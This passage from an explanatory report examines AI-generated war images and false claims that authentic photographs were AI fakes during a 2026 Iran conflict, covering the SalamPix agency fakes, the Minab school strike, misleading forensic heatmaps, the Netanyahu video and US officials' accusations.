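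The forensics company Neuramancer examined five suspicious pictures for Der Spiegel and classified three as likely AI-generated: an aerial view of an Iranian aircraft carrier, a portrait of Ali Khamenei with his son Mojtaba, and an embassy building in Niger. A fourth, of an explosion in Tehran, contained traces of the image generator Flux 2. The fifth, of Iranian schoolgirls, showed no sign of AI. ANP's 1,000 blocked images therefore probably include genuine photographs, so adding all 1,000 to any count of fakes would be a mistake.

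In the DW article *Fact check*, Baig and Kietzmann (2026) re-examined the SalamPix pictures that DW had used. One purported to show a street in Tehran after a missile strike. The writing on a wall and a car was in no known script, and windows bulged outwards when they should have been flat. In another picture, a man aiming a gun wore two different shoes and was missing part of his hand.

Such errors are easy to find once someone has a reason to look. But DW receives an average of 140,000 agency pictures a day, and ANP about 60,000 from 129 partner agencies. Staff cannot examine each one, so they vet the supplier and trust what it sends. German courts accept this under a doctrine called agency privilege, which generally lets publishers rely on a recognised agency until they have concrete reasons for doubt. The SalamPix case is good evidence that professionals took fakes for real, but weaker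 evidence that the pictures would have fooled an editor who studied them.

The Decoder's headline calls the pictures Iranian propaganda. The photographer's admission of passing on unlabelled images from a Revolutionary Guards platform supports that for some of them, but the description fits others badly because they don't flatter the government. The caption of the picture with the gunman said he was a member of the Iranian security forces firing on protesters in January 2026, and a SalamPix picture from 2022 with similar errors showed protesters fighting the security forces in the city of Mahabad. Whoever made those two may only have wanted pictures that would sell.

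Kaptur cites a 2026 study by Lars Bauernschmitt of the Hochschule Hannover, who surveyed 534 people in the industry. It found that 23.6% of media outlets had unintentionally published AI-generated content, up from 18.6% a year earlier. Outlets can report only the mistakes they have discovered, so the true share is probably higher. The press made similar mistakes before generative AI. In 2008 the Revolutionary Guards added a fourth rocket to a photograph of a missile test. AFP distributed the image, and newspapers around the world put it on their front pages.

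### When viewers reject real pictures

The "liar's dividend", a term from 2018, is the advantage someone gains by dismissing authentic evidence as AI-generated. Marchl and colleagues noticed that false claims about the Iran war were increasingly claims that authentic evidence was AI-generated.

Some people who call a real picture fake sincerely believe it is. In the largest of the three viewer tests, people recognised 45% of the fakes and 67% of the real clips. If someone judges war pictures equally well, and 100 of every 1,000 they see are fake, they will correctly reject 45 fakes but also reject about 300 of the 900 real pictures. Nearly nine in ten of their accusations will be wrong. Anyone who wants to discredit a real photograph can therefore expect support from many people who sincerely think it is fake.

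### The Minab school and its graves

The best-documented denials concerned the attack on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab on 28 February. Investigators analysed more than 30 satellite images, 28 videos and 30 photographs for Amnesty International's *USA/Iran*. A satellite image from 10:23 on the morning of the attack shows the school intact. One from 4 March shows its western half in ruins and damage to at least 12 structures in the neighbouring Revolutionary Guards compound. The school had once belonged to that compound but had its own walls and gates by 2016.

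Amnesty concluded that American forces had struck the school, probably with a Tomahawk missile and possibly because they relied on outdated intelligence. President Trump said on 9 March that "Iran or somebody else" was responsible. The Pentagon opened an investigation, and in July members of Congress demanded its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

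The death toll is less certain than the attack. Amnesty gives the Iranian authorities' figure as 156, including more than 120 children, while earlier reports gave official figures from 165 to about 170. Amnesty could not confirm any total, because it had no access to the site and the internet shutdown kept it from speaking directly to witnesses and families.

In early March Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted an aerial photograph of rows of new graves for the victims. Some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called it AI-generated. In India, Shashank Shekhar Jha, a lawyer and supporter of the governing party, contradicted them by saying it was a real photograph of Indonesia during the Covid pandemic. His post drew more than 600,000 views.

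Alt News' *Mass burial of students in Iran* refuted them by identifying the burial site as the cemetery in Minab. Its checkers compared a picture of the site from Iran's embassy in India with Google Maps. Reuters had also published Araghchi's photograph but credited it to Iranian sources, so its publication alone was not independent confirmation.

Some people also claimed that video of the wrecked school came from a 2014 attack in Peshawar, Pakistan. DW found that claim to be false, and Grok gave users similar wrong answers.

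Iranian officials made these denials easier. Iran's embassy in Austria posted its AI-generated picture of a bloody schoolbag on the day of the attack. Amnesty describes real videos from the site that show dozens of dusty backpacks, some apparently stained with blood. Mahsa Alimardani of Witness told Tuquero that the exposure of such fakes gave "ammunition for people denying the actual bombing occurred".

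Viewers also had good reasons to distrust the source. A resident of Minab told Amnesty that officials refused to give families their children's remains until after a single state-run funeral, with Shia prayers even for Sunni victims. The government used the dead for propaganda, but that doesn't affect whether the photograph of the graves was real.

The Iranian government can benefit from the same doubt. In April the pro-Israel commentator Eyal Yakoby posted an AI-generated picture of blood-soaked streets in Tehran as evidence of the killing of protesters in January. Sardarizadeh and Full Fact exposed it. Witness had received real photographs of blood on a pavement in Shiraz, which showed only the ground because the photographers could not safely raise their phones. Yakoby's more dramatic fake was easier to share than these photographs, but also easier to disprove. Alimardani and Rigot argue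 that it helped the government dismiss all such evidence.

### False heatmaps and the photograph of a Tehran crowd

Some accusers added heatmaps that looked like scientific proof. A heatmap is a coloured overlay that shows where a measured value is high or low, and forensic software can use one to mark suspicious parts of a picture. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) examined a case involving photographs of a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran on 1 March. Erfan Kouchari took them for a state-affiliated news agency, and The Guardian and The Telegraph published them.

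An X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist posted heatmaps of the photographs, along with answers from Gemini and ChatGPT, and concluded that AI had very likely generated them all. Nikos Sarris, a media verification researcher, noticed that the heatmaps marked no meaningful flaws. He added that detectors of AI-generated images usually judge a picture as a whole, while tools that look for older kinds of editing more often map particular areas. İlke Demir, who runs a company that traces the origin of media, thought AI had produced the heatmaps themselves. Their legend read "Low / High / Map", which makes no sense as a scale.

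The evidence that the photographs were real was much stronger. A second photographer, Hamid Vakili, had recorded the same scene seconds later from another position. Kouchari also published his original files beside the edited versions. The people were in the same positions in both, but he had heavily changed the light and colour, which may be why the published pictures looked artificial. His post got 615 likes before he deleted it.

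Abaca Press distributed both photographers' work to clients, as it had the SalamPix fakes. Editors therefore could not rely on the agency's name to distinguish the fakes from authentic pictures of a strike on Tehran.

The New York Times faced a similar accusation. On 9 March it published a photograph of crowds in Tehran after the announcement that Mojtaba Khamenei would succeed his father as supreme leader. The same day, an X account called the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute said the picture showed signs of digital manipulation and called it "manufactured". Its thread drew more than 600,000 views, and screenshots spread among Iranians abroad.

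The account relied partly on error level analysis, which resaves a JPEG image at a known level of compression and maps how much each part changes. An area pasted in from another file may change differently from its surroundings. The result is meaningful only if the file analysed is close to the original. Craig Silverman, a journalist who covers digital deception, found that the account had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the buttons and text around the photograph. A screenshot is a new file with its own compression traces, which cannot show whether the original was authentic.

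The account also published a "normal map" of the screenshot, a kind of display Silverman calls "forensic cosplay". Designers of 3D graphics use normal maps to simulate how light falls on a surface. Making one from a flat photograph only turns differences in brightness into coloured patterns, as it would with any picture.

The Times replied that the analysis misrepresented how compressed images ordinarily behave. That answers the accusation, but the Times was defending itself. Outsiders can check the Niloofar Square scene against a second photographer's pictures. There is still no good reason to think the crowd image is fake, but anlen and Alimardani mention no second set of pictures for it, so the argument for its authenticity depends more on the newspaper's reputation and on the failure of the evidence against it.

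A false heatmap works because it is hard to refute briefly. Someone can post one in a minute, but refuting it requires explaining compression, screenshots and what a detector does, and few of the people who saw the heatmap will read that explanation.

### The Netanyahu video

In March a rumour spread that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. He joked about it in a video on 15 March, but people then said that AI had made the video and took it as evidence that he was dead. EDMO called this a viral case of "reverse disinformation".

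GetReal Security, a company that detects AI-generated media, found no sign of AI in the video. That result alone would be moderate evidence, since detectors miss many fakes. Other images and videos of the same event are much stronger evidence, and they confirm that it took place. Even proof that the video was fake would not have shown that the politician was dead, since a living politician can publish an AI-generated video.

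Netanyahu's own office had given people some reason for suspicion by publishing the video in which an AI-generated voice speaks Farsi for him.

### President Trump's accusation and the threat to broadcasters

On 15 March Trump accused Iran of using AI as a "disinformation weapon". He also accused Western media of "close coordination" with Tehran but offered no evidence, according to The Decoder, which cites Reuters.

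The accusation against Iran was partly true, because official Iranian accounts had published AI-generated fakes. But there is no good evidence that the government was responsible for most of the war's fakes.

Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, both cited pictures of the USS Abraham Lincoln burning as an example of fake images. The pictures were false, though AI did not produce all of them. The attack had a real basis, because US Central Command acknowledged that Iran had launched missiles. Hegseth said on 19 March that Iran invented such images "to lie to their own people". That can only partly explain them, because most Iranians had no internet access at the time and many of the posts about American carriers that Cyabra found were in Spanish.

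Correctly identifying one fake can also cast doubt on real losses. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council told Tuquero that the White House seemed increasingly determined to link any setback in the war to Iranian disinformation. Anyone who concluded from the carrier fake that pictures of Iranian successes were generally AI-generated would have been wrong about the real damage at American bases. Brooking added that the government had made itself "blind" to foreign influence operations by closing the FBI and State Department offices that tracked them.

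Brendan Carr, the chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), went further and threatened to revoke broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the war. The FCC licenses radio and television stations but not newspapers or social media platforms, so the threat could not apply to X, TikTok or Facebook, where the Times had found the fakes. But it could discourage a station from showing authentic footage of a successful Iranian strike, because an editor who wasn't certain the footage was real would risk the licence less by leaving it out.
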